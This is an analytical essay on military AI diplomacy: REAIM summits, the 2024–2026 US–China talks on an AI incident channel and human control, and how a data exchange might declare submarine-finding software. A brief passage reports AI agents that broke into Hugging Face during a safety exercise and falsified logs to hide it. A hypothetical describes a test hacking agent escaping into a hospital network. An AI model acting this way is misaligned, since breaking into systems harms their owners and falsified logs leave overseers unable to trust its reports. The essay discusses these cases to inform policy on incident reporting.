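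On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour, as Nguyen reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which sounds less ambitious than a working group, although much depends on what states agree to discuss. The dialogue will share diplomats' time with the separate talks on autonomous weapons. In November states extended those talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

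### Going on without the United States and China

Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to continue with REAIM regardless of how much the two leading states take part. Middle powers created the summits, and Horowitz and Kahn think militaries now want most to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. UN diplomats tend to focus on restrictions, while armed forces are already buying and fielding these systems. The summits connect the two groups. If the summits stopped, states would keep adopting AI under a patchwork of hasty policies and have fewer chances to learn from each other's mistakes.

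This is a good argument for accidents inside one military, as it was for the Political Declaration. It is weaker for crises between states, because a crisis line or an exchange of policies needs both sides. Most of the endorsing states with a dangerous rival have one that did not endorse the text. Ukraine is on the Spanish list without Russia, Pakistan without India, South Korea without North Korea, Armenia without Azerbaijan, and Japan and the Philippines without China. Greece and Türkiye, which have disputed waters and airspace in the Aegean for decades, are an exception, since both endorsed it. They could start by telling each other how much their patrol drones may do without an operator, but as NATO allies they already have other ways to talk.

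Critics are right that a forum without the two leading AI powers cannot affect the race between them, but they put too much weight on attendance. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 without having to slow down or reveal anything, and endorsing Pathways to Action would not have changed that. Their withdrawal has reduced contact between American and Chinese officials at the summits, although both governments still sent delegations to A Coruña, much smaller than the ones they sent to Seoul.

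Middle powers may have more influence as customers. If several dozen defence ministries wrote the same testing and documentation requirements into their contracts, American companies that wanted to sell to them would have to comply, and might find it cheaper to build every version of a product that way. The Pentagon would then get better-documented systems without agreeing to anything. This could spread safer practices to a country that has left the process, but it would not narrow that country's lead.

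The fourth summit, which Kenya will host in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, should make it clearer whether the endorsing states will go that far. Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) reports that the summit will focus on putting commitments into practice. The states could use it to tell each other which of them have published their methods for legal reviews, received visitors or opened a crisis line, though Pathways to Action doesn't require them to report on any of this.

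## The US–China alert channel and pledges of human control

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest REAIM text, but the two have made several small arrangements with each other since 2024. American officials say the most recent came in November 2026, when the two presidents agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from Presidents Biden and Xi's meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. That meeting led to talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Both governments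 described the Geneva talks politely afterwards, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that they produced no joint statement or project.

There was no second round of talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames how both governments staffed the talks, using diplomats and White House officials rather than institutions that understood advanced models and had authority over them. Both explanations could be right, since distrust would explain why the talks achieved so little and the lack of a responsible institution would explain why nobody kept them going.

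Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

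The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still allows AI to search radar data for incoming missiles, assess the threat and recommend a response. If such a system gave a false warning, a president with ten minutes to react would still make the decision, but on bad information. The Los Angeles Times says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. That description is closer to UN resolution 80/23, which the United States opposed, than to what the presidents affirmed.

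### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and released it only to selected organisations. According to the Los Angeles Times, people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

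China also had its own reasons. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that China's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Xi had also begun to speak of "technological loss of control", the danger that Chinese officials had brushed aside in Geneva.

The two governments gave different accounts of the Beijing summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese spokesperson announced that the presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

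Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed only on television that they had discussed the subject. Trump wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

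### Two versions of the September agreement

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York around 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That week, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

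The White House published the outcome on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Each provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text set the next exchange for "by November 2026", which allowed for an earlier meeting than the Chinese text's "in November 2026".

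The two governments' accounts also used different names for the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House reported that the presidents had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government reports the other's agreement.

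Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Separately, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Shenzhen

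In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI. The readout specified no limits on military systems, as the Czech outlet Centrum.cz pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

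Bessent is the source for the military pledge, which he described on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which sounds as if they were still to be negotiated. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

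VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the pledge. As of 20 November, the United States had not published any account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons, so it neither contradicts nor confirms what Bessent described.

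| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Written: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | An official summary echoed the point |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the fact sheet; Trump and Bessent talked about guardrails on television | A spokesperson announced a dialogue between the governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | Written: a dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | Written: a dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents" |
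| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken: human involvement in military decisions (Bessent); "joint guardrails" to come (Trump) | Written: guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Bessent also gave two versions of the pledge in the same interview. The first covered "any military decisions", which would include an air defence battery that fires on its own. Under the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved a campaign and then let software choose every target would satisfy the second version but not the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how the pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it.

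Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI because it lets them decide faster than an opponent. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. An officer would then be involved in every strike but might do little more than press a button.

The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

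### What an incident channel needs

A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes some existing rules. California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to report, and Chinese rules call for rapid reporting.

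The American reporting duties are in state laws, so the federal government might not be the first to hear. Karson and Koh judge that reporting systems in both countries are still underdeveloped, but they don't think the governments should wait for better ones before setting up the channel.

The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents to call about. Triolo suggests a low threshold that would probably include an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh set a higher threshold, counting only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

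These thresholds would give different results for real incidents. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If they had broken into a Chinese platform, Triolo's threshold would have required a call. The Karson and Koh definition might not have required one unless the break-in had endangered people or property. A low threshold means more calls, many about harmless events, but it also gives the people at each end regular practice.

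US officials might find it awkward to share their own threshold for advanced hacking abilities in AI models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test for these abilities, and the Asia Society explains that publishing the threshold could reveal what American cyber operations can do. Any threshold agreed with China would have to be separate from the classified one.

Staffing is a problem for both governments. The US government's main experts on testing advanced models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can only make recommendations. In April, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days over his earlier job at Anthropic. Bessent has the president's backing, but his department has little experience with AI and few people to spare. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services and the foreign ministry handles talks,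 but no agency specialises in the risks of the most advanced models.

Karson and Koh propose that the State Department and CAISI run the American end of the alert channel, and that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration run the Chinese end. The State Department already hosts the US side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications on nuclear matters, so it has experience running such an office. Neither government appears to have publicly assigned responsibility for the channel.

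The recipient also has to know who sent a message. A forged report that an American AI agent was loose in Chinese banks could cause the panic the channel is meant to prevent. Verifying the sender is probably the easiest requirement to meet, since the two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. But a message that does come from the other government may still be false.

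A secure line only helps if someone answers it, and Karson and Koh recount that American calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Callers must give 48 hours' notice to use the Defense Telephone Link. If a company took the full 72 hours to report an escaped AI agent and officials then booked a call, China would hear about it after five days.

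To make an answer more likely, Karson and Koh recommend routine exchanges between emergencies and a channel run by civilians, because governments tend to cut off military contacts when relations worsen. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want to include both military and civilian cybersecurity officials, and would adapt existing defence channels for physical incidents involving military AI. Civilian channels may last longer, but the incidents most likely to start a war involve armed forces, whose commanders would have to get the message quickly.

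Each warning also reveals sensitive information. To help the other side stop an agent, the sender has to describe how the agent breaks into systems, and the victim may show which intrusions it can detect. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect such information. They could limit messages to the technical facts needed to stop the damage, such as the addresses the agent uses. Even so, a government whose escaped agent was far more capable than anything its rival knew of would have a reason not to send a warning.

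### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan argued in November 2026 that the dialogue and channel make more sense as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Bessent had similarly described the proposal as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to Lonergan, both governments want the military advantages of AI but worry about its risks, particularly where it might influence decisions about nuclear weapons. China had warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

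The arrangement works as a confidence-building measure if it makes misreadings less likely, even if it does not slow American or Chinese research. Its defenders will have difficulty showing that it reduces misreadings until the channel has staff and rules.

Some American experts think little more is possible for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and neither country's position encourages restraint. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation.

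MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for a modest dialogue in which the two sides exchange technical practices on shared risks and keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. The Geneva talks support this approach, because the dispute over export controls crowded out everything else. But the excluded subjects are how each country affects the other's strength in AI, so a dialogue that avoided them could hardly lead to limits.

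The Asia Society expects something more ambitious over a year or two, with technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures that start with cybersecurity and biosecurity. Even this would not be an arms control treaty.

### An escaped agent and a secret programme

Suppose an American company is testing a hacking agent, and it escapes and breaks into a hospital's network in Chengdu. Chinese investigators would see a skilled attack from American addresses and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that others could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

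With a working channel, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts within hours that the agent had escaped from a test, which addresses it was using and how to block it. If Chinese officials followed these instructions and the intrusion stopped, they would have some evidence that the warning was honest. It would not be proof, because an intelligence service caught in an attack could also call it off and blame an accident, though that excuse would become less believable each time it was used. Still, an early and useful warning would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait before retaliating.

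Contact could also help the victim recover. Hugging Face contained its intruders with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had prevented his team from using them for defence, Roytburg reports. Hugging Face could download the Chinese model without asking anyone, but another victim might need technical help that only the other country's developers could give.

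A secret programme poses a different problem. Suppose the intelligence service of either country spends two years building a narrow AI system that finds flaws in the software of power grids, ports and military command networks. The system works as intended and never leaves the service's computers. The service saves thousands of ways into its rival's networks for a crisis. The rival still controls its nuclear weapons, but it can no longer be sure that its orders would get through.

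The September agreement does not require the first state to mention any of this. There has been no incident, so there is nothing to report through the channel. The state could discuss AI risks with its rival every few months without raising the programme. It would also comply with the Lima statement and with either version of Bessent's pledge, because people would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons or start an attack.

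Sisson's definition of incidents includes deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents during research, so it could cover the programme once someone used it. She wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems, but a warning after the programme had been used would come too late to prevent the lead. Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. That is sensible for an alert channel, since neither side would keep answering a line it associated with accusations of spying. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed would not fill the gap either, because a government could explain how it tests commercial models and leave out the ones its spies use.

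### What the announcement of Mythos achieved

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's abilities offers some evidence of what happens when a state learns that a company in a rival state has made a sudden advance. No agreement required the announcement, but it had much the same effect as a notification under a confidence-building measure, and a few weeks later the US and Chinese governments were discussing an emergency channel. Sullivan, who had called the Trump administration's earlier approach laissez-faire, said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

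The link is strongest for the May talks, because officials drew it themselves. By September, other events had caused alarm. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger of superintelligence. These events probably had more to do with the idea of an incident channel, which suits runaway agents better than a model whose developer restricts access to it.

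None of this limited what such models may do, who may build them or how many copies a state may run. The June executive order invited American developers to give their government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary and China has no part in it. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department unilaterally tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

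The announcement gave both governments a reason to talk, but it also made the American lead more visible and gave the United States a reason to keep it. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair" and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

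Disclosure was also easier here than it would be for a weapon. Anthropic, a private company, wanted other organisations to use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software, so it had to tell them what the model could do. An intelligence service with a similar tool would want its targets to leave those flaws unrepaired, so it would have strong reason to keep the tool secret.

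## What a data exchange for military AI could contain

Armed forces seldom have a reason like Anthropic's to describe their own AI. A data exchange would have them do so anyway, on a fixed form by a fixed date, as the Vienna Document does for brigades and tanks. No group of states appears to have set one up for AI. Researchers have suggested parts of one since 2020, but most of their suggestions concern how a state tests and manages its AI, and few would have the state reveal what AI it owns.

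### Proposals from 2020 to 2025

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that until states have fought with a new technology, they can't be certain how it changes the unwritten rules of war. For example, two navies may disagree about whether sinking an uncrewed vessel is an act of war or a minor provocation, and discover this only after one of them has done it. One reason to borrow from Cold War measures is that talks can help states learn such things sooner. But Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney expect those measures to fail today unless governments adapt them to current conditions.

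Horowitz and Paul Scharre then compiled a longer list of confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Among other measures, they suggest that states publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do. The United States already handles legal reviews of weapons this way, promoting strict reviews in general while keeping individual reviews private.

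CNAS acknowledges that if the measure works, a rival will test its systems better and field more effective ones. A government therefore has to decide whether it has more to fear from enemy AI that malfunctions or from enemy AI that works. A malfunction is probably the greater danger with a drone patrolling near a disputed island, but software that finds missile submarines may well be more dangerous if it works, because it would threaten the weapons that deter a nuclear attack.

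According to Shoker and colleagues, the suggestions from the 2023 workshop on foundation models held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley included system cards. In a system card, a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. A military card would also cover the danger that operators trust the system too much. A government could publish a card without giving anyone access to the model, but a rival could not confirm it, and governments may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A less revealing option was for each state to define which capabilities need extra approval and to name who gives it.

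In May 2024 UNIDIR asked delegates from all the UN's regional groups to score possible measures from 1 to 4 for acceptability and impact. Puscas reports that national AI strategies were the most acceptable, at 3.7. Publishing information about legal reviews scored 3.0 for acceptability, and a new UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI scored 2.5. Delegates expected the most impact from agreed principles for particular high-risk uses, which scored 3.6 for impact and 3.2 for acceptability. The differences are small, and the delegates did not represent the whole UN. The list of measures is more informative than the scores, because none of the ten measures would have a state declare which AI systems its forces use.

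Miotto's proposal comes closest to a data exchange. States would add AI to the defence planning information they already share, giving estimates of research spending, planned purchases of weapons that use AI, and new doctrines. They could question each other about this information at the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine, which brings together chiefs of defence, diplomats and academics. A state that fielded a new type of vehicle with AI navigation would demonstrate it to the others without sharing the code or the training data.

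This has a precedent in cybersecurity. OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities. The research that Miotto cites suggests that even unfriendly states will exchange doctrines and describe how they organise their cyber forces, but only friendly ones will let each other watch cyber exercises. States would probably treat military AI the same way.

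He leaves out software inspections, which he thinks states would refuse. He argues that when a drone with AI navigation appears at a border, the neighbour cares more about why it is there than about how well its software works. This is reasonable for a reconnaissance drone, but it doesn't apply to software for finding submarines, because a rival mainly needs to know how well that software works.

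*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) also presents such measures as a way forward while global talks on military AI are deadlocked. The deadlock is partly due to a belief that states must trade off security against ethics and law. AI's rapid development and mix of civilian and military uses have encouraged this belief.

### Rules for autonomous systems that meet at sea

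The best-known proposal copies the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. In the late 1960s, their ships bumped into one another, and their aircraft passed close by or made threatening movements. According to FAS, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow in 1972. It did not require either side to give up ships, but captains had to take steps to avoid collisions and stay out of the other navy's formations. The navies also agreed on ways to tell each other about submarines and ship movements, and met regularly to discuss problems.

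CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would do the same for machines, especially in the air and at sea. It is needed because software can't use judgement, as a captain can, to interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous vessel follows its programming even in situations its programmers never foresaw, and nobody can call it back if it is out of radio contact. If it opens fire, the other side may not know whether anyone intended it to.

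Suppose an uncrewed vessel detects a foreign submarine and starts to follow it. Under the provisions that CNAS discusses, the vessel's navy might already have told the other side that it was sending autonomous vessels into a disputed area. The vessel might show a light or broadcast a signal that marks it as autonomous, follow agreed rules on manoeuvring, and fire only if fired at. If something went wrong, officers on both sides could use a hotline at once and review the incident later at a regular meeting.

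The main advantage of such rules is that outsiders can see whether a vessel follows them. A foreign crew can't read the vessel's code, but it can measure by radar how close the vessel comes. Some rules also give states a reason to comply. One reason to take prisoners is that killing soldiers who surrender teaches the enemy to fight to the death. Similarly, if every navy programmed its vessels to fire only when fired on, none would gain much by shooting first.

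But rules fail when breaking them gives an advantage. Before the First World War, the law on capturing merchant ships assumed that a warship would be on the surface. Submarines that surfaced to comply exposed themselves to attack, and their commanders soon stopped complying. A vessel that trails submarines could raise a similar problem, because it is useful only if it stays close and its navy would have little interest in keeping it at a distance.

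Markings have weaknesses too. A navy could mislabel a vessel, and the same vessel may act on its own in one mode and under remote control in another. Even operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. Shoker and colleagues recall the dispute over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a UN report in 2021 described as an autonomous weapon. Outsiders could not determine how far it had acted without an operator. CNAS also considers areas that autonomous systems would have to avoid. Governments would find it hardest to agree on these areas where they are most needed, because staying out of disputed waters can look like giving up a claim to them.

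The record of similar agreements is mixed. Many people credit the 1972 agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents between their ships and aircraft continued. Still, in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's military, called for US–China measures that would include AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

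Few people have worked out the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement is feasible. One person at a workshop on the subject believed that participants had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than everyone combined had spent before.

An incidents agreement would probably help most with accidents and misreading. It would govern how the vessel in the example behaves near the submarine, but not the software that found it, so a navy could follow every rule and still locate all its rival's submarines.

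### A sample declaration for submarine-finding software

A declaration would have to cover the software as well. Suppose a navy has a program that analyses recordings from seabed microphones, patrol aircraft and uncrewed vessels and marks the sounds most likely to come from submarines. An operator then decides what to do about each sound.

The Vienna Document and Miotto's proposal both exclude warships, so states would have to widen the form before using it here. Its headings would then apply roughly as follows.

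| Heading | What the navy would declare | Who could check it | How the navy could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The program's purpose and version; the aircraft, vessels and shore stations that use it; whether an operator must confirm each result | Rivals with satellites could count the aircraft and vessels, but not copies of the program | List the program as a tool for marine research |
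| Planned deployments | Units that will receive the program next year; new sensors; the budget | Rivals could read public budgets and watch ships lay cables | Pay for the work under general software or oceanography |
| Notice of large tests | Dates, sea area, and the number of vessels and aircraft, 42 days ahead | Any navy or satellite that can watch the area | Test on stored recordings instead of at sea |
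| Observation | A demonstration against a submarine whose position the observers know | The invited observers | Install an older version, or choose waters where the program does badly |
| Questions about unusual activity | An explanation within 48 hours, for example of why search vessels are gathering in one place | The state that asked, using its own sensors | Call it a survey, or change only the software, so that nobody sees anything to ask about |

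The equipment entries would be the most reliable part of the inventory. A navy that declared 20 uncrewed vessels and owned 60 would risk exposure whenever they were in port. But other states would have to take the navy's word for the purpose of its software. If the navy described a program as a tool for tracking whales, that might be true, but the program could also help detect ships, since it has to recognise engine noise to separate it from whale calls.

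Data on planned deployments would give a rival the most time to react. Laying hundreds of kilometres of seabed microphones usually takes several years, during which the rival could develop decoys or plan other patrol routes. A software improvement might come with no such warning.

Notice of tests looks useful because large trials at sea are easy to see and might cause alarm. A duty to give notice would cover the final trial but miss most of the earlier testing, which would need no ships. Engineers could run a new version of the program on last year's recordings, which include submarines whose positions the navy already knows, and compare its answers with those of the old version.

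Observers at a demonstration could reasonably suspect that the host had chosen an easy or a poor case. They could ask the host to run the program on recordings of their own submarines, but those recordings would help the host detect those submarines later. Using an old submarine or an artificial source of noise would avoid that risk, but the result would be weak evidence of how well the program works against a modern submarine.

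Questions about unusual activity would have a similar drawback. If a rival noticed that search vessels kept turning up where its submarines were, it would have a strong reason to ask for an explanation, but asking would confirm that the submarines had been there. A state that asks about troops near its border reveals nothing as valuable.

### Why software fits the form badly

Some of these problems arise because states keep their submarines' locations secret. Others would affect a declaration on almost any military AI.

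Copying software costs almost nothing, but a tank can belong to only one brigade at a time, and building more takes factories and months. A navy can install the search program on one vessel or on a hundred, so the number of copies would reveal little about its strength. A sensible form would count vessels, microphones and computers, which are harder to multiply. Those counts still wouldn't distinguish a fleet with excellent software from an otherwise identical fleet with poor software.

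An update can also change a system overnight. A navy might declare version 4 in December and send version 5 to every vessel by satellite in January. Requiring it to report every update would send its rivals hundreds of notices about minor repairs, while requiring it to report only important ones would let it decide which were important. States could instead agree on a list of changes that must always be reported, such as connecting the program to a weapon or letting it act without an operator. Such a list would cover changes in what the program may do, but not a big improvement in how well it does the same job.

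Civilian and military versions of AI software look alike. The Vienna Document addresses this problem for vehicles with photographs of the interior. The equivalent for software would be to show other states the code, the trained model and the data, which owners most want to keep secret. An article in Lawfare observes that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules for others to cite when they object.

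The test scores a government declares for a system depend heavily on who runs the test and what they choose to measure. Suppose a navy's submarine-detection program examines 10,000 sounds a day, of which five come from submarines. It catches four of the five and wrongly marks 1% of the other sounds, or about 100. The navy could truthfully declare either that the program finds 80% of submarines or that 96% of its alarms are false, since only four of the 104 are real. A government would choose the first figure to impress its rival and the second to seem harmless.

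States could agree to report both numbers, but these would vary with the program's alarm threshold, the depth and noise of the water, and the type of submarine. To compare two navies' programs fairly, someone would have to run both on the same recordings, which neither navy would want to supply.

Self-reporting has a poor record even where states have agreed on a form. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report on relevant activities, but Puscas describes their submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, though unwillingness has been the bigger and more persistent problem. A government may report no major change even though its biotechnology industry has advanced a great deal. Reports can also contain mistakes because officials lacked time or agencies failed to coordinate. When other states notice such discrepancies, reporting increases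 the suspicion it was meant to reduce.

A form on military AI would be at least as prone to such mistakes. A defence ministry might not know that a contractor had replaced the model inside the search program, and so could send a false entry in good faith. A rival that discovered the replacement could not easily tell whether the entry was a mistake or a lie.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

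The annual exchange under the Vienna Document suits armies that take years to buy a new tank, but AI software develops faster. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

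If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows roughly tenfold in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 is about 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 is roughly ten). The best public models in November could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so at a steady pace the figure a year earlier would have been under three hours. The table applies the same calculation to the Vienna Document's intervals and to a more frequent exchange.

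| Interval | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 48 hours, to answer a question about unusual activity | About 1% |
| 42 days, for notice of an exercise | About 30% |
| Three months, for a quarterly exchange | About 80% |
| One year, for the annual exchange | About tenfold |

These figures measure software work, not military power. A tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean a navy will find ten times as many submarines or detect them ten times as far away. Its search program can't detect a sound that never reached a microphone, and it is trained on recordings that may take years to collect. Navies also tend to test and approve software slowly, so a vessel may carry the same version all year while commercial models improve.

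Progress on software tasks probably has an indirect effect on the search program, because a navy's engineers can use better coding models to write, test and repair it, which shortens the time between versions. It is hard to say by how much, because an outsider would see neither the engineers' tools nor their results. The calculation is a reason to distrust a year-old description of the software, but it does not show how much the software has changed.

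On these numbers, the Vienna Document's quick procedures would work much better than its yearly form. A question answered within two days would still concern the system that had caused the alarm. The list of vessels and sensors would go out of date slowly, since shipyards do not double their output every few months. The entries on versions and performance would need updating more often.

Quarterly reports would be more current, but they would mean four times as much work for governments that often fail to complete the one form a year required under the Biological Weapons Convention. It might be better for states to submit a yearly list of equipment and a short notice whenever they make a change they have agreed to report, such as connecting a program to a weapon. The questions would still need regular revision. Critics of the biological weapons forms have warned that science could overtake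 the questions on them, and questions about AI would probably become obsolete sooner.

### Proving a declaration without exposing secrets

Even a current and honest declaration reassures nobody who suspects it of being false. The obvious answer is to let the other side check, but checking has a cost of its own. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered this as the main reason why arms control is so rare. Their argument, which *The Manhattan Trap* summarises, runs as follows:

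1. Building weapons is expensive, so two rivals could both gain from an agreement to limit them.
2. Neither will keep its side without evidence that the other is complying, and that evidence requires access to the other's forces.
3. Access tends to reveal more than compliance. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds none of the banned missiles also see which weapons it does hold.
4. With too little access, a state can't trust its rival. With too much, it may give the rival information that threatens its security, and it may prefer the cost of an arms race.

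The transparency–security tradeoff means that an agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to reassure one side without endangering the other. There may be no such level for many weapons.

A trained model is an extreme case. The surest way to check what the search program can do is to give the inspectors its weights, so that they can run it on any recording they like. But they could also copy the program for their own navy in minutes, or test it on thousands of artificial sounds until they found ones it missed, then modify their submarines to match. An inspector who has looked inside a tank can't copy it that easily, and learns much less about how to defeat other tanks of that type.

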